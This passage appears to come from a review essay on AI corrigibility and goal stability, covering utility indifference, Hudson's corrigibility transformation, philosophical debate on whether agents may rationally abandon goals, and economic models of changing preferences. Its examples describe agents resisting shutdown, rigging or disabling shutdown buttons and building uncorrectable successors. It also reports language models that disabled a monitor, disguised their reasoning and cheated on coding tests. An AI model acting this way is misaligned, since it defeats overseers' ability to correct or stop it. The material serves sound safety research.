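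Even the better design can't correct a mistake in the permanent goal. Soares and colleagues imagine an agent whose goal is to maximise people's internal satisfaction, and whose programmers assume they can stop any alarming behaviour by saying they are dissatisfied. The agent would try to learn whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, but it would resist being switched off, even if the programmers wanted to stop it from drugging everyone.

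An agent may also be able to influence the facts that determine what it should do. *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) describes a robot that gives wristbands to concertgoers who are old enough to drink, and later serves at the bar. Half of the guests are old enough, and the robot can judge this by appearance with two-thirds accuracy. It earns 1 point for serving a guest who has a wristband and loses 1 for serving a guest who doesn't. It also loses 1 point if it asks for identification, or if a human check, which covers 1% of guests, catches it making a mistake.

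The robot can expect just under 0.5 points per guest if it gives wristbands only to guests who look old enough, and 0.99 if it gives them to everyone, so it gives them to everyone. The rule about whom to serve is sensible, but it depends on a fact that the robot controls. An agent that learns its values could similarly steer its teachers towards values that are easy to satisfy.

*Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) reviews a more developed kind of value learner, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which the agent helps a person whose values it has to infer from what the person does. In some simple problems, this agent meets all of Soares and colleagues' criteria for corrigibility, because an instruction to stop is good evidence that stopping is best. But the agent may ignore the instruction if the person is not fully rational, or if the agent started with inaccurate assumptions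 about what people value, which are what its designers would most need to correct.

### Making the agent indifferent

A different approach lets the agent keep a possibly faulty goal but removes its motive to resist correction. Soares and colleagues study the simplest kind of correction, a button that tells the agent to shut down. They want an agent that meets five conditions:

1. It shuts down if someone presses the button.
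2. It doesn't try to prevent anyone from pressing the button.
3. It doesn't try to get the button pressed.
4. It builds successors only if they obey the button too.
5. Otherwise, it pursues its normal goal.

Rewarding the agent for shutting down is the obvious solution, but it is hard to choose the right size of reward. Suppose normal operation is worth 10, shutting down after the button is pressed is worth 4, and the programmers have a 50% chance of pressing it. The agent expects 7, so it would give up 1 unit to disable the button and get 9. If shutting down is worth 16 instead, the agent expects 13 and would do better by making sure someone presses the button. It might do something harmful to provoke the programmers into pressing it.

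*Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010) proposed calculating an agent's reward so that the agent has no preference about whether a given event happens. In the original example, an AI has explosives attached to it and a person holds the detonator. The designer chooses an event that would set off the explosives, such as a particular result of a quantum measurement, and adds a correction to the utility of every world where the event happens, so that those worlds are worth as much on average as the worlds where it doesn't. The AI then gains nothing by changing the event's probability. An advantage of this method is that nobody needs to understand the AI's goals to apply it.

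Soares and colleagues adapt this method to the button. If nobody presses it, the agent gets its normal utility U_N. If someone does, the agent gets its shutdown utility U_S plus a correction f, which depends on the agent's earlier action a:

f(a) = E[U_N | not pressed, a] − E[U_S | pressed, a]

If normal operation is worth 10 and shutdown is worth 4, the correction f is 6, and the agent expects 10 whether or not someone presses the button. It therefore won't give up any utility to change the probability of a press. It will also shut down properly after a press, because the correction is fixed by then and the agent can only affect U_S.

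Before anyone presses the button, an agent using this formula behaves exactly like one that pursues its normal goal and believes nobody will ever press the button. Soares and colleagues show that this leads to two serious failures.

The first involves successors. Suppose the agent is writing software to control heavy machinery on a building site. Making the software stop the machines safely after a shutdown command takes slightly longer, which lowers normal utility by 0.01. Without this feature, the value of a shutdown falls from 4 to −1,000. The agent leaves the feature out because the correction offsets that loss. Whether or not a shutdown command comes, it expects 10 without the feature and 9.99 with it. An agent of this kind accepts shutdown itself but won't give up even a little utility to ensure that its successors do.

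The LessWrong entry *utility indifference* makes a related criticism of an early version of the method. It treats the minus sign in front of a utility function in the correction as a reason for suspicion. In the building-site example, that minus sign makes the agent's compensation grow as the shutdown gets worse.

The second failure is that the agent may arrange for the button to be pressed after bad news. Suppose the agent gets 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If it only watches, it expects 5. But it could build an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button would then stay unpressed only if the coin landed heads, so normal operation would be worth 10, and the correction would give the agent 10 after tails as well. The agent therefore builds the arm, as though committing to shut down after bad news could prevent the bad news. An agent that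 couldn't reach the button might commit to doing something destructive after bad news so that the programmers would press the button.

A later method, causal indifference, avoids both failures. As Carey and Everitt explain, the agent considers what would happen if something outside its control set the instruction, instead of treating the instruction as evidence about everything else. Fixing the button as unpressed doesn't make the coin any more likely to land heads, so the arm is useless. The agent also prepares for having to shut down, so it has a reason to build successors that obey. But it has no reason to keep people properly informed, so they may not know when to press the button.

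Indifference can apply to ordinary changes of goals as well as to shutdown, which is an extreme one. Armstrong and O'Rourke consider an agent that pursues one reward, R, until a set time and another, R′, afterwards. At the switch, it receives a one-off correction equal to what it could still have earned from R minus what it now expects to earn from R′. If those amounts are 10 and 7, the correction is 3. If the agent prepares for the switch and raises what it expects to earn from R′ to 9, the correction falls to 1 and the total is still 10. The agent therefore neither resists the change nor prepares for it. They prove that the agent acts optimally for R before the switch and for R′ afterwards. In the concert robot example, the correction cancels the benefit of handing out extra wristbands.

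Armstrong and O'Rourke acknowledge that the correction is not stable, because an agent would expect no gain or loss from deleting it. They suggest a slightly smaller deduction for R′, which would give the agent a weak reason to keep the correction. Armstrong had already warned in 2010 that an AI that redesigns itself might not stay indifferent, or might change its goals in some other way that defeats the purpose. This is a serious weakness in a method for self-modifying agents, because an agent with no reason to resist a change of goals may also have no reason to preserve its indifference.

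The amount of compensation also depends on when one calculates it. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) examines a simple version in which the agent receives what it would expect to earn from the point where it meets the button. If the agent would earn 2 from there but could earn 5 by a route that avoids the button, compensation of 2 leaves it with a good reason to take the other route.

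### The corrigibility transformation

Hudson (2026), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, first published in 2025, offers a more radical solution. It turns an existing goal into a new one that accepts updates, in three steps:

1. Give the agent a way to refuse any update at no cost, so that each action includes a decision to accept or refuse.
2. For each action, estimate how well the agent would do by its original goal if it took that action and refused all updates.
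3. Reward the agent with that estimate as soon as it chooses the action, whether it accepts updates or not, and add a small bonus if it accepts. The agent cares only about this immediate reward.

In Hudson's example, an agent has to reach a target by crossing a tile that may trigger a shutdown request. It can detour to press a button that disables the requests. Suppose the bonus for accepting is 1 and the values under the original goal are as follows.

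| Action | Original value | New reward |
|---|---|---|
| Go directly, refuse requests | 10 | 10 |
| Go directly, accept requests | 5 | 11 |
| Press the button first, refuse requests | 9 | 9 |
| Press the button first, accept requests | 9 | 10 |

Under its original goal, the agent goes directly and refuses to shut down. If it couldn't refuse, it would make the detour, because 9 is more than 5. Under the new goal, it goes directly and accepts, which is what the designers want. The option to refuse is essential even though the agent never uses it under the new goal, because it makes the detour pointless and so keeps the value of disabling the requests out of the estimates.

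Hudson proves that the new goal is corrigible and that the agent performs as well as before until someone requests an update. The proof assumes that the original goal doesn't include its own survival as an end in itself, and that an action has the same results whichever goal the agent has. The second assumption resembles the one that excluded Alice from Everitt and colleagues' model. Hudson thinks the transformed agent would probably do better if the second assumption were false, because people would be more willing to cooperate with an agent they could correct.

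The transformation is consistent with the argument for keeping one's goals, because that argument assumes that an agent's goals concern what happens later, and the transformed agent's goal doesn't. The future affects its choices only through the estimate of how well an agent with the original goal would do. Designers who use the method therefore have to make sure that the agent is as short-sighted as they intend and that its estimates are accurate.

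Hudson tested the method in a small simulated world with two tiles that could each shut the agent down. Only one was an authorised channel, and the agent was supposed to accept its requests and disable the other tile. With both tiles active, the transformed agent accepted an authorised shutdown in 89% of 64 training runs, close to the maximum, since the authorised tile sent a request only 90% of the time. Agents with ordinary training did so in 6% of runs, and a large reward for shutting down raised this only to 9%. Of the agents that had no option to refuse, 62.5% disabled the authorised channel.

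A test on three language models is harder to interpret. Hudson gave them programming tasks that they could pass only by cheating, and told them that a monitor would shut them down if it detected an intention to cheat. When the models could disable the monitor, they did so 73% of the time. A prompt describing the transformed goal reduced this to 1%, but it included an instruction to act as though they would disable the monitor "without actually disabling the monitor", so the models may have done little more than follow that instruction. Attempts to disguise their reasoning also fell, from 17% to almost zero, which is better evidence because the prompt didn't forbid disguise. The models still cheated about 92% of the time, as Hudson intended, since the method makes an agent accept correction without improving its goal.

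The method also has gaps. If the agent can block updates without giving anything up, it has no reason not to, so Hudson advises designers to make sure that interfering with the update channel always requires it to give something up. The agent might also block an update by accident, or do serious damage before anyone requests one.

Successors are a problem here too, so Hudson extends the method to them by penalising any action that creates an agent that won't accept correction, and by letting the original agent refuse updates on its successors' behalf, so that it loses nothing by making them correctable. The penalty requires a list of the actions that create agents that won't accept correction. Hudson suggests that, for now, the list could consist of training a neural network on a goal that would lead it to resist correction, and leaves a full definition to later work.

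## The case that reason allows an agent to give up its goals

An agent that uses the present-goal standard gives up a goal only when it expects the change to serve its current goals. In *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* (2025), the philosophers Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler argue that instrumental rationality requires less than this, and that an agent can abandon a final goal, even one it could easily have achieved, without making any mistake about means and ends.

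### The timing problem

Southan and colleagues distinguish means-rationality, which is taking suitable means to the ends one has, from ends-rationality, which is choosing the ends themselves for reasons. The argument for goal-content integrity relies only on means-rationality, because Omohundro and Bostrom want a conclusion that holds for agents with almost any goals, including absurd ones. The objection then runs like this:

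1. Means-rationality concerns only the goals an agent has.
2. As long as the agent has a goal, it has not yet failed at that goal by abandoning it.
3. Once it has abandoned the goal, it may do nothing to achieve it, but the goal is no longer its own.
4. So at no time does the agent violate means-rationality by abandoning a goal.

Suppose that on Monday Ronya has the goal of eating cake whenever someone offers it to her. Nobody offers her any before she gives up the goal that night. On Tuesday someone offers her a slice, and she declines. This is a failure by the old goal, but she no longer has that goal, so she hasn't failed at any goal she had at the time.

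Southan and colleagues claim only that it is not irrational for an agent to give up its goals. They accept that keeping a goal usually makes success more likely, so an agent that protects its goals is normally behaving rationally. They don't predict that advanced agents will drop their goals, or suggest that the agents would benefit from doing so.

An agent may also have non-instrumental reasons to keep a goal. Suppose the last human on Earth wants to have consistent values, then stops caring about consistency and is worse off as a result. This person has made a mistake about their own well-being, but not an instrumental mistake. An AI might have no well-being and no moral beliefs. For such an AI, the instrumental reason to keep a goal may be the only one, so it matters whether that reason amounts to a requirement.

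### Wide and narrow scope

Philosophers disagree about what means-rationality requires. Suppose a woman intends to run a marathon and believes she must train for it, but doesn't intend to. Something has gone wrong, and there are two accounts of what she has to do about it.

- Narrow scope: if she intends the end and believes the means is necessary, she is required to intend the means.
- Wide scope: she is required not to combine intending the end, believing the means is necessary, and failing to intend the means.

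On the narrow reading, she has to start training, while the wide reading also lets her give up the goal of running the marathon. Way's *Defending the Wide-Scope Approach to Instrumental Reason* describes the wide requirement as a choice between intending the means and not intending the end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Instrumental Rationality* lists a third way to comply, which is to stop believing that the means is necessary. It also reports the objection that these options are not equally rational. All three satisfy the wide requirement, but deciding that marathons take no training seems less rational than starting to train or giving up the goal.

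The wide reading supports Southan and colleagues' argument because it lets an agent stay rational by dropping a goal, as people often do when they discover what a plan would require them to sacrifice. The narrow reading supports it less, because an agent that has a goal must take the necessary means to it, and keeping the goal may be one of those means. But even the narrow requirement applies only while the agent has the goal, so an agent whose goal lapses violates neither requirement.

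Self-modification is harder to justify because the agent usually decides to give up the goal before actually losing it. In the meantime, it still has the goal but refuses a means to it, which the wide reading also prohibits.

### Marian and the wall

Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take her two days. Unless she presses a button on the first day, she will lose this goal overnight and never finish the wall. She knows this but doesn't press the button. She paints on the first day, as her goal requires, and stops on the second, but by then she no longer has the goal.

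The delay objection, as Southan and colleagues call it, is that a goal for tomorrow can require action today. If the paint shop will be closed tomorrow, Marian has to buy her paint today. It is hard to see why she must buy the paint but doesn't have to press the button.

Southan and colleagues agree that an agent normally shouldn't deprive itself of means it will need later, but they make an exception when the means is the goal itself. If Marian runs out of paint, she will later want a blue wall and be unable to have one. If she loses the goal, she will no longer want the wall, so she never fails at a goal she still has.

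Critics reply that Marian makes her mistake on the first day, before she loses the goal. She wants the wall to be blue, knows that it won't be unless she presses the button, and decides not to press it. A person is means-irrational when she refuses a means she believes to be necessary, whether or not she achieves her goal, since even a perfectly rational person can fail through bad luck.

The critics seem to have the stronger argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) reports considerable agreement that people violate some requirement if, at the same time, they intend an end, believe they will achieve it only if they intend a certain means at that time, and don't intend the means. Because of the timing condition, a new doctoral student who intends to get a degree needn't yet intend to submit the final paperwork. She can trust herself to do it when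 the dissertation is finished. Marian can't trust herself in this way, so she meets every condition for incoherence on the first day.

The reasoning behind the exception for goals also seems to excuse irrational choices. Suppose a dying woman wants her niece to inherit her house, and knows that this will happen only if she signs a will today. If she doesn't sign, the house will go to someone else after she has died and no longer has any goals, so she will never fail at a goal she still has. She would still be irrational not to sign. Southan and colleagues could answer that signing is an ordinary means, not the goal itself. But they treat goals differently because no failure occurs while the agent has the goal, and that is also true of the woman.

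Part of their case holds. If Marian stops wanting a blue wall at the same moment she turns away from the button, she never has the goal while refusing the means. An agent therefore doesn't violate means-rationality just by changing its goals, but it can do so by arranging the change while it still has the old goal.

The requirement also covers only necessary means. Suppose Marian's housemate has a 30% chance of finishing the wall without her. Pressing the button is then no longer necessary, so she can leave it alone without being incoherent in the encyclopedia's sense. Pressing it still has higher expected utility. If a blue wall is worth 10 to her and pressing guarantees that she finishes it, pressing is worth 10 and not pressing is worth 0.3 × 10 = 3. Anyone defending the present-goal standard would therefore do better to appeal to expected utility than to means-rationality, but they would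 again have to settle whose utility function to use.

### Which goals score the future

An agent can score its whole future by the utility function it has at the start, as the realistic agent in Everitt and colleagues' model does, or score each step by the function it will have at that step, as the hedonistic agent does. The two totals are equal for an agent whose goals never change, but they differ for Marian. Assume she is again sure to finish the wall if she presses the button, and nobody will finish it for her if she doesn't. Without the goal, she would spend the second day reading, which is worth nothing by her first-day goals and 12 by her later ones, on some common scale. The last row of the table shows a third possibility, in which she counts only failures.

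| What Marian adds up | Press | Don't press | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value by her first-day goals | 10 | 0 | Press |
| Value by the goals she has at each step | 10 | 12 | Don't press |
| Failures at goals she has at the time | 0 | 0 | Either |

Southan and colleagues claim only that abandoning a goal doesn't frustrate the agent, not that it satisfies the agent. Their view is closer to the third method than to the hedonistic agent's method, which critics have suspected them of assuming. Marian can foresee that the wall won't be blue and still regard this as irrelevant, because by then a blue wall won't be her goal.

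The tie in the third row fits a claim about what is permitted, but it disappears once success is uncertain. With a 10% chance that the paint will run out, Marian can expect 0.1 failures if she presses and none if she doesn't. An agent that tried to minimise its failures would then have a reason to drop every difficult goal. Southan and colleagues can avoid this result because they don't say that a rational agent minimises anything, but this leaves unclear how an agent that looks ahead should choose whether to press.

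Some critics argued instead that the timing problem affects only short-sighted agents. Suppose an agent can make 10 paperclips today by either of two methods, but one of them will also make it want cakes instead of paperclips from tomorrow. The methods tie if the agent counts only today's paperclips, but if it counts five days' production at the same rate, keeping its goal yields 50 paperclips and changing it yields 10. Southan and colleagues reject this diagnosis too, because they intend their argument to cover agents that plan far ahead.

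The disagreement is largely about what it means to have a goal. *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making*, a reply to the philosopher Wolfhart Totschnig, traces the usual argument that a utility function is final to the idea of an agent "purely fixated upon maximising this function". If wanting a blue wall means wanting the world to contain one, an agent that has this goal and can foresee the future already has a reason to press the button. If a goal is just an end that the agent currently intends to bring about, having it may give the agent no reason to care what happens once it intends something else. Critics doubt that this second kind counts as a goal, because an employee who claims to have the goal of finishing a report but doesn't mind whether it ever gets finished hardly has that goal.

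If Southan and colleagues are right, we cannot infer from an agent's rationality alone that it will keep its goals. Its goals could drift a long way without any flaw in its reasoning about means. But their argument gives no reason to expect drift, and an agent built to score the future by its first utility function would resist it anyway. Designers may well build such agents, partly because people seem to be somewhat similar and partly because the alternatives are awkward, as shown by the hedonistic agent that rewrites its own goal.

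### Rationality one moment at a time

Southan and colleagues look for a time at which the agent is irrational and don't find one. Their argument assumes that an agent must be irrational at some particular time, if it is irrational at all, and so leaves out irrationality in how what it wants on Monday relates to what it wants on Tuesday. Ferrero (2012), in *Diachronic Constraints of Practical Rationality*, observes that the stock examples of rational requirements all concern attitudes held at the same time, and that it isn't obvious whether any genuine requirements hold across time.

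The philosopher Brian Hedden holds that no rational requirement links what an agent wants at one time to what it wants at another. On his view, called time-slice rationality, what an agent ought rationally to do at any moment depends only on its state of mind at that moment. The agent should treat its beliefs about what it wanted yesterday or will want tomorrow as it would treat beliefs about what other people want. Someone who wants A on Monday and B on Tuesday is then no more irrational than two neighbours who want different things.

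One attraction of the view is that an agent can decide what to do without first solving problems about personal identity. If a machine scanned a traveller, destroyed the body and built an exact copy elsewhere, the copy could decide what to have for lunch without knowing whether it was the same person as the traveller. This should appeal to anyone thinking about software, which is easy to copy, merge and restore from a backup.

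Time-slice rationality supports Southan and colleagues' case less than it first appears to. Marian at the button is a single time-slice. She wants a blue wall and knows how to get one, so given her present state of mind, she should press the button. This holds even if her later self counts as another person, because she would have the same reason to stop a hired decorator from losing interest in the job.

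On this view, therefore, some deliberate changes of goals are irrational, but an agent is never irrational for having changed. Each time-slice has a reason to protect its goals, but the next has no duty to restore any that were lost. If an accident or a persuasive stranger changes the goals despite this protection, later time-slices will protect the new ones. One would expect the agent's goals to be stable for long periods, with occasional shifts that nothing in the agent tends to reverse.

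### Reasoning about ends

Southan and colleagues set aside ends-rationality, because an agent that chooses its ends for reasons could obviously come to reject one of them. Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, argues that a highly capable agent with a goal of any complexity can't avoid reasoning about which ends to have.

Even "maximize paperclips" is a badly underspecified goal. Someone has to decide whether staples count, or paperclips 20 nanometres long, or ones so flimsy they would snap when used. If an object counts only when somebody could clip paper with it, the agent has to leave some paper and some people in existence. The designers can't settle all such questions beforehand, so the agent will have to learn what its final goal is.

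Learning a final goal seems impossible because of a difficulty that Petersen calls Hume's dilemma, after the philosopher David Hume, who held that beliefs can't change a person's goals without the help of some further goal. If the agent revises its final goal for a reason, it must have judged the goal by some other standard, and that standard looks like its real final goal. If it revises the goal for no reason, the change is arbitrary and the agent hasn't learned anything.

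People do appear to give up their final goals. Ebenezer Scrooge comes to value warmth and company over money, and most readers think his values changed for the better. Happiness is such a vague goal that working out what it consists in is hard to distinguish from choosing new final goals, so it doesn't help much to reply that Scrooge always wanted happiness and only found a better means to it.

Petersen's solution draws on specificationism, the view that some practical reasoning consists of making vague goals more specific. The agent adjusts its goals and beliefs until they cohere, and any of them can be revised. Coherence is supposed to be substantial enough to guide the agent but too formal to be a goal itself. A goal that both requires and forbids paperclips under 20 nanometres has to change, and so does a goal of making paperclips from a material that the agent believes doesn't exist.

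Petersen counts Dewey's value learner, which has a pool of possible utility functions, as a coherence reasoner. The example only partly helps the argument, because the agent needs a criterion for deciding which utility function is right. One could call this criterion its real final goal, which brings back the first half of Hume's dilemma. Petersen admits that it is a mystery how to specify the criterion.

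Petersen holds that coherence also applies across time. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pains except those that will fall on a Tuesday. Sharon Street developed the case using a character called Hortense, who books painful surgery for a Tuesday to save a little on anaesthetic. Hortense knows that when Tuesday comes she will be horrified and cancel, so she may have to hire thugs to drag her to the hospital. She also has to outwit her later self, who will remember every detail of the plan.

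Petersen thinks Hortense is best described as changing her final goals twice a week, which violates goal-content integrity. Such a deep conflict is evidence of two agents in one body. A time-slice theorist can disagree, because even if Hortense spends a lot on thugs, she may be doing the best she can on both Monday and Tuesday by the desires she has that day.

Petersen therefore allows a coherence reasoner's final goals to change. They should become more precise and consistent as it learns, but it should resist arbitrary replacements like the one Marian faces. Petersen also thinks that such reasoning makes an ethical superintelligence more likely than Bostrom allows. He acknowledges that coherence alone may not be enough, citing Allan Gibbard's example of a thoroughly coherent Caligula who wants as much suffering as possible.

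### Being able to reconsider and wanting to

The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon argue more directly that, since people can ask whether their goals are sensible, a machine that surpasses people intellectually should be able to do so too. It should then recognise that single-mindedly producing paperclips isn't worthwhile. This conflicts with Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. Dung explains in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* that Müller and Cannon reject the thesis only for the sense of "intelligence" needed to argue that an uncontrolled superintelligence would endanger humanity.

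Dung accepts that a superintelligence with the goal of making paperclips would probably be able to reconsider that goal, and might even write the best ethics papers. But Dung argues that it may have no motive to change, since a better goal would usually mean fewer paperclips and insight into ethics gives it no reason to accept fewer. This reply works even if Southan and colleagues are right that dropping the goal would not be irrational, as long as nothing in the agent favors dropping it.

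A commenter in *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid*, a forum thread about Müller and Cannon's paper, argues that people are different because their desires come from many instincts that don't fit together neatly. On this view, ethical reasoning consists in weighing some of these desires against others, and it can't create a desire from nothing. If so, reflection could change a person a great deal, but an agent with a single desire would have nothing to weigh it against. Petersen could still answer that the agent has to work out exactly what its one desire is.

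Dung also considers Olle Häggström's argument that a superintelligence would be motivated to act morally. Its premises are that there are objective moral truths, that a superintelligence could know them, and that anyone who sincerely judges an act to be right is thereby motivated to do it. In a 2020 survey, about 65% of specialists in the foundations of ethics accepted or leaned towards the first premise, and about 41% the third. Dung replies that the third premise is a claim about which judgements count as moral. If a machine announced that killing is wrong and then killed everyone, philosophers who accept the premise would conclude that it had never sincerely judged killing to be wrong, so the premise does not rule out such a machine.

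People do revise their final goals. Dung suggests that people's final goals might really be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which nobody revises. This suggestion is as hard to refute as Stigler and Becker's claim that tastes are fixed.

Dung's other, more promising suggestion is that people's final goals may depend on their reasoning in a way that those of AI systems don't. In reinforcement learning, designers can train a system to pursue almost any reward with great skill, including a pointless one, and game-playing systems have learned to collect points by going round in circles. As Dung says, it is an open question whether designers could produce a broadly capable agent with just any reward. If they couldn't, that would limit the goals such an agent could start with, but it wouldn't give the agent a motive to revise them. On Dung's account, the agent's goals would stay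 as training left them until something other than its own reasoning changed them. Müller and Cannon, by contrast, would expect its reasoning to lead it to give up any goal that wasn't worth having.

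## Planning for preferences that will change

An agent that foresees a change in its goals has to decide what to do now, whether or not the change would be rational. Economists have worked on this problem since the 1950s, though usually for milder changes than a new final goal. Shefrin (2025) notes that when economists talk about changing utility functions, they typically mean that people appear to change their minds. For example, someone plans to start a task tomorrow, then puts it off again when tomorrow comes.

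### Strotz's consumer

Strotz (1956), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, imagined a person who has to spread a fixed stock of consumption over a period of time. If we divide the period into years, the person at time τ gives a plan the value

Φ(τ) = Σ λ(t − τ) × u(C(t), t)

Here C(t) is consumption in year t, u is the utility it brings in that year, and λ is a weight that depends on how far away the year is, not on its calendar date. The weight on a given year therefore increases as the year approaches.

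Suppose a person gives pleasures a weight of 1 now, 0.6 next year and 0.5 the year after. The person can have a pleasure worth 10 next year or one worth 14 the year after. Today these are worth 6 and 7, so the person plans to wait. A year later they are worth 10 and 8.4, so the person takes the smaller pleasure at once, even though everything has turned out as expected. Strotz proved that people who keep reconsidering their plans will always stick to them only if they discount at a constant rate, as with weights of 1, 0.6 and 0.36. With those weights, the person would prefer the earlier pleasure both today and a year later.

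Strotz didn't think it irrational for a person's later preferences to conflict with their earlier ones, but he thought a rational person would take the conflict into account. One strategy is precommitment, which means removing later options or attaching a penalty to them. The other is consistent planning, which means choosing the best plan among those one will actually follow. Strotz called people who use neither strategy spendthrifts.

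People will even give up money to restrict their own later choices. Strotz mentions savings clubs that pay poor returns, and chose to receive a university salary over twelve months instead of nine, although being paid sooner would have earned useful interest. We should expect people to regret such arrangements later, at least briefly, because otherwise they wouldn't have needed them.

### The potential addict

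In *Rationality in Economics*, Hammond reduces the problem to two choices, using an example first published in 1976. A person is deciding whether to try an addictive drug. They would most like to take it for a while and then stop, and would least like to become an addict. But they know that once they start, they will want to continue.

```
First choice --+-- start ---- Second choice --+-- stop in time
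               |                              |
               |                              +-- continue (addiction)
               |
               +-- refuse
```

At the first choice, the person prefers stopping in time to refusing, and refusing to addiction. At the second, they prefer continuing to stopping. What happens depends on how they plan:

- A naive planner ignores the coming change. It starts, intending to stop, and becomes an addict.
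- A sophisticated planner predicts that it would continue, so it doesn't count stopping in time as a real option. It refuses, because that is better than addiction.
- A resolute planner decides to start and then stop, and keeps to this plan even though it would by then prefer to continue.

In Everitt and colleagues' model, the ignorant agent resembles the naive planner because it wrongly expects its successor to follow its present policy. The realistic agent resembles the sophisticated planner.

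Hammond considers the naive planner obviously irrational. The sophisticated planner is rational in a sense, but only because it recognises that it is playing a game against its later self, who will make the second choice with different tastes. It also gets only its second-best outcome, because the decision comes in two stages. If it could settle everything in a single choice, it would start and then stop. Hammond points out that this conflicts with a principle behind most theories of rational choice, which is that an agent's outcome should depend on which outcomes are available, not on the order of its decisions.

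### McClennen's defence of resolute choice

The philosopher Edward McClennen developed the theory of resolute choice as an alternative to sophisticated choice. Lotito, in *Dynamic inconsistency in choice and different models of dynamic choice*, sets out McClennen's analysis, in which each way of planning violates one of these principles:

- Equivalence of forms: it makes no difference whether an agent fixes its whole plan in one move or carries it out step by step.
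- Dynamic consistency: an agent carries out the plan it adopted unless it learns something new.
- Separability: at each stage, an agent chooses as it would if it were meeting the remaining options for the first time.

| Planner | Equivalence of forms | Dynamic consistency | Separability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Keeps | Violates | Keeps |
| Sophisticated | Violates | Keeps | Keeps |
| Resolute | Keeps | Keeps | Violates |

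McClennen developed this idea for agents whose tastes stay the same but who weigh risks in ways that violate expected utility theory. Lotito applies it to Hammond's addict.

The main argument for giving up separability is that keeping it takes a lot of resources. McClennen, in *Rationality, Constitutions, and the Ethics of Rules*, calls precommitment a second-best solution because it uses up scarce resources and only partly aligns people's choices with their plans. Andreou, in *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice*, similarly argues that using resources to penalise or eliminate one's later options may be needlessly roundabout if a rational agent can simply make a resolution and follow through.

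*Temptation and Preference-Based Instrumental Rationality* (2017) gives the example of someone who plans to stream one episode of a show during a coffee break, but wants to watch another once the first is over. If she foresees this and leaves her phone at her desk, she watches nothing, although both before and during the break she would rather watch one episode than none. If she had instead stuck to her plan, as resolute choice recommends, she would have got an outcome she preferred to watching nothing at both times.

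The difficulty comes when the first episode ends and she wants to watch another, because it isn't clear why an earlier plan should outweigh what she wants now. The philosopher Natalie Gold describes self-control as a problem of cooperation between a series of short-lived agents, and observes that standard decision theory gives them no rational way to exert willpower. The earlier agents can only try to influence the later ones. Gold's solution is team reasoning, a theory that originally explained cooperation in groups. On this approach, the viewer asks what she should do as a person who lasts through the whole day, rather than what would best satisfy her at this moment.

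Team reasoning is plausible for the viewer, who will soon be back at work with her usual preferences. It is less plausible for an agent that has permanently changed its final goals. A successor that wants only B has no obvious reason to count itself as part of a team with an agent that wanted only A.

### Binding a later self

Strotz opens with lines from the *Odyssey*, in which Odysseus (Ulysses) wants to hear the Sirens without steering towards them and wrecking his ship. He has his crew tie him to the mast and tells them to tighten the ropes if he begs for release. Hammond describes this as finding a new option that leads to the best outcome without facing the second decision.

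An agent that can bind itself doesn't need to be resolute. Gallow points out that an agent that can give itself an intention and remove its later ability to revise it will behave exactly like a resolute agent. Self-modification might make this easy, since an agent that can rewrite its successor's goals may also be able to rewrite how its successor makes decisions. But the successor must not be able to undo the change, and an agent that can modify itself freely may have trouble preventing this.

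Parfit's example of a young Russian nobleman involves a deeper change than temptation. In several years the nobleman will inherit vast estates, which he intends to give to the peasants because of his socialist ideals. He knows these ideals may fade, so he signs a document that will give the land away automatically and can be revoked only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise to refuse, even if he later asks her himself. He tells her that his ideals are essential to him, and that if he loses them, she should regard the man who asks as a corrupted later self, not as the husband she made the promise to.

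Strotz had raised the same question about trusts whose makers later try to revoke them, and doubted that it had a principled answer, since "the individual over time is an infinity of individuals". In practice, Strotz would let people commit their future spending if the commitment started at least a couple of years later, because people are fairly impartial between two distant dates. The nobleman would satisfy this rule, but it was meant to guard against impatience, and distance doesn't make him any more impartial between his ideals and the ones that might replace them.

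Binding also prevents an agent from responding to what it learns. Strotz thought people don't bind themselves more often because they are unsure of their future tastes and opportunities and will give something up to keep their options open. Suppose that, by the nobleman's present ideals, there is an 80% chance that giving the land away would be worth 10 and a 20% chance that he will discover it would do harm worth −10. If he binds himself, he can expect 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6. If he doesn't bind himself and his ideals survive, he will give the land away only if it would help, which is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8. If his ideals don't survive, he will keep the land, which is worth 0. He should therefore bind himself only if the chance of losing his ideals is more than 25%. He could do better by asking his wife to consent if he has learned something new and refuse if he has merely stopped caring, but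 she would have to be able to tell the difference.

### Trading with each self in turn

If other people can predict how an agent's goals will change, they can profit from it. Suppose that on Monday an agent wants only A, and on Tuesday it will want only B. It owns a machine that will make B at the end of the week, and a trader owns one that will make A. On Monday the agent pays the trader $1 to swap machines. On Tuesday it pays another $1 to swap back. It ends up with its original machine and $2 less, and if its goals keep alternating, the trader can repeat this indefinitely. Each trade served the agent's goals at the time. But if money is useful for making both A and B, the agent would have done better by both Monday's and Tuesday's goals without trading.

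This resembles the money pump, a standard argument against circular preferences. Someone who prefers *a* to *b*, *b* to *c* and *c* to *a* will pay a little for each swap and keep returning to where they started. Hammond warns that the argument proves less than it seems to. If the amount the person will pay shrinks with each round, they may lose a few small sums without going bankrupt.

Foresight is also an easy defence for an agent whose preferences change. A sophisticated planner realises on Monday that it would swap back on Tuesday, so it doesn't pay for the first swap. *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency* examines cases where tastes change but the naive and sophisticated plans coincide. Even a naive planner then never revises its plan, which makes it less vulnerable to a Dutch book, a set of deals that together guarantee a loss.

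The possibility of exploitation therefore doesn't show that changing one's goals is irrational. *Pragmatic Arguments for Rationality Constraints* (2008) reaches a similar conclusion about such arguments in general. The arguments offer advice only to agents that want to be able to make their decisions separately, without coordinating them ("disunification"), and not lose by it. The philosopher Isaac Levi goes further and denies that these arguments have any force when the choices come at different times.

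### A series of upgrades

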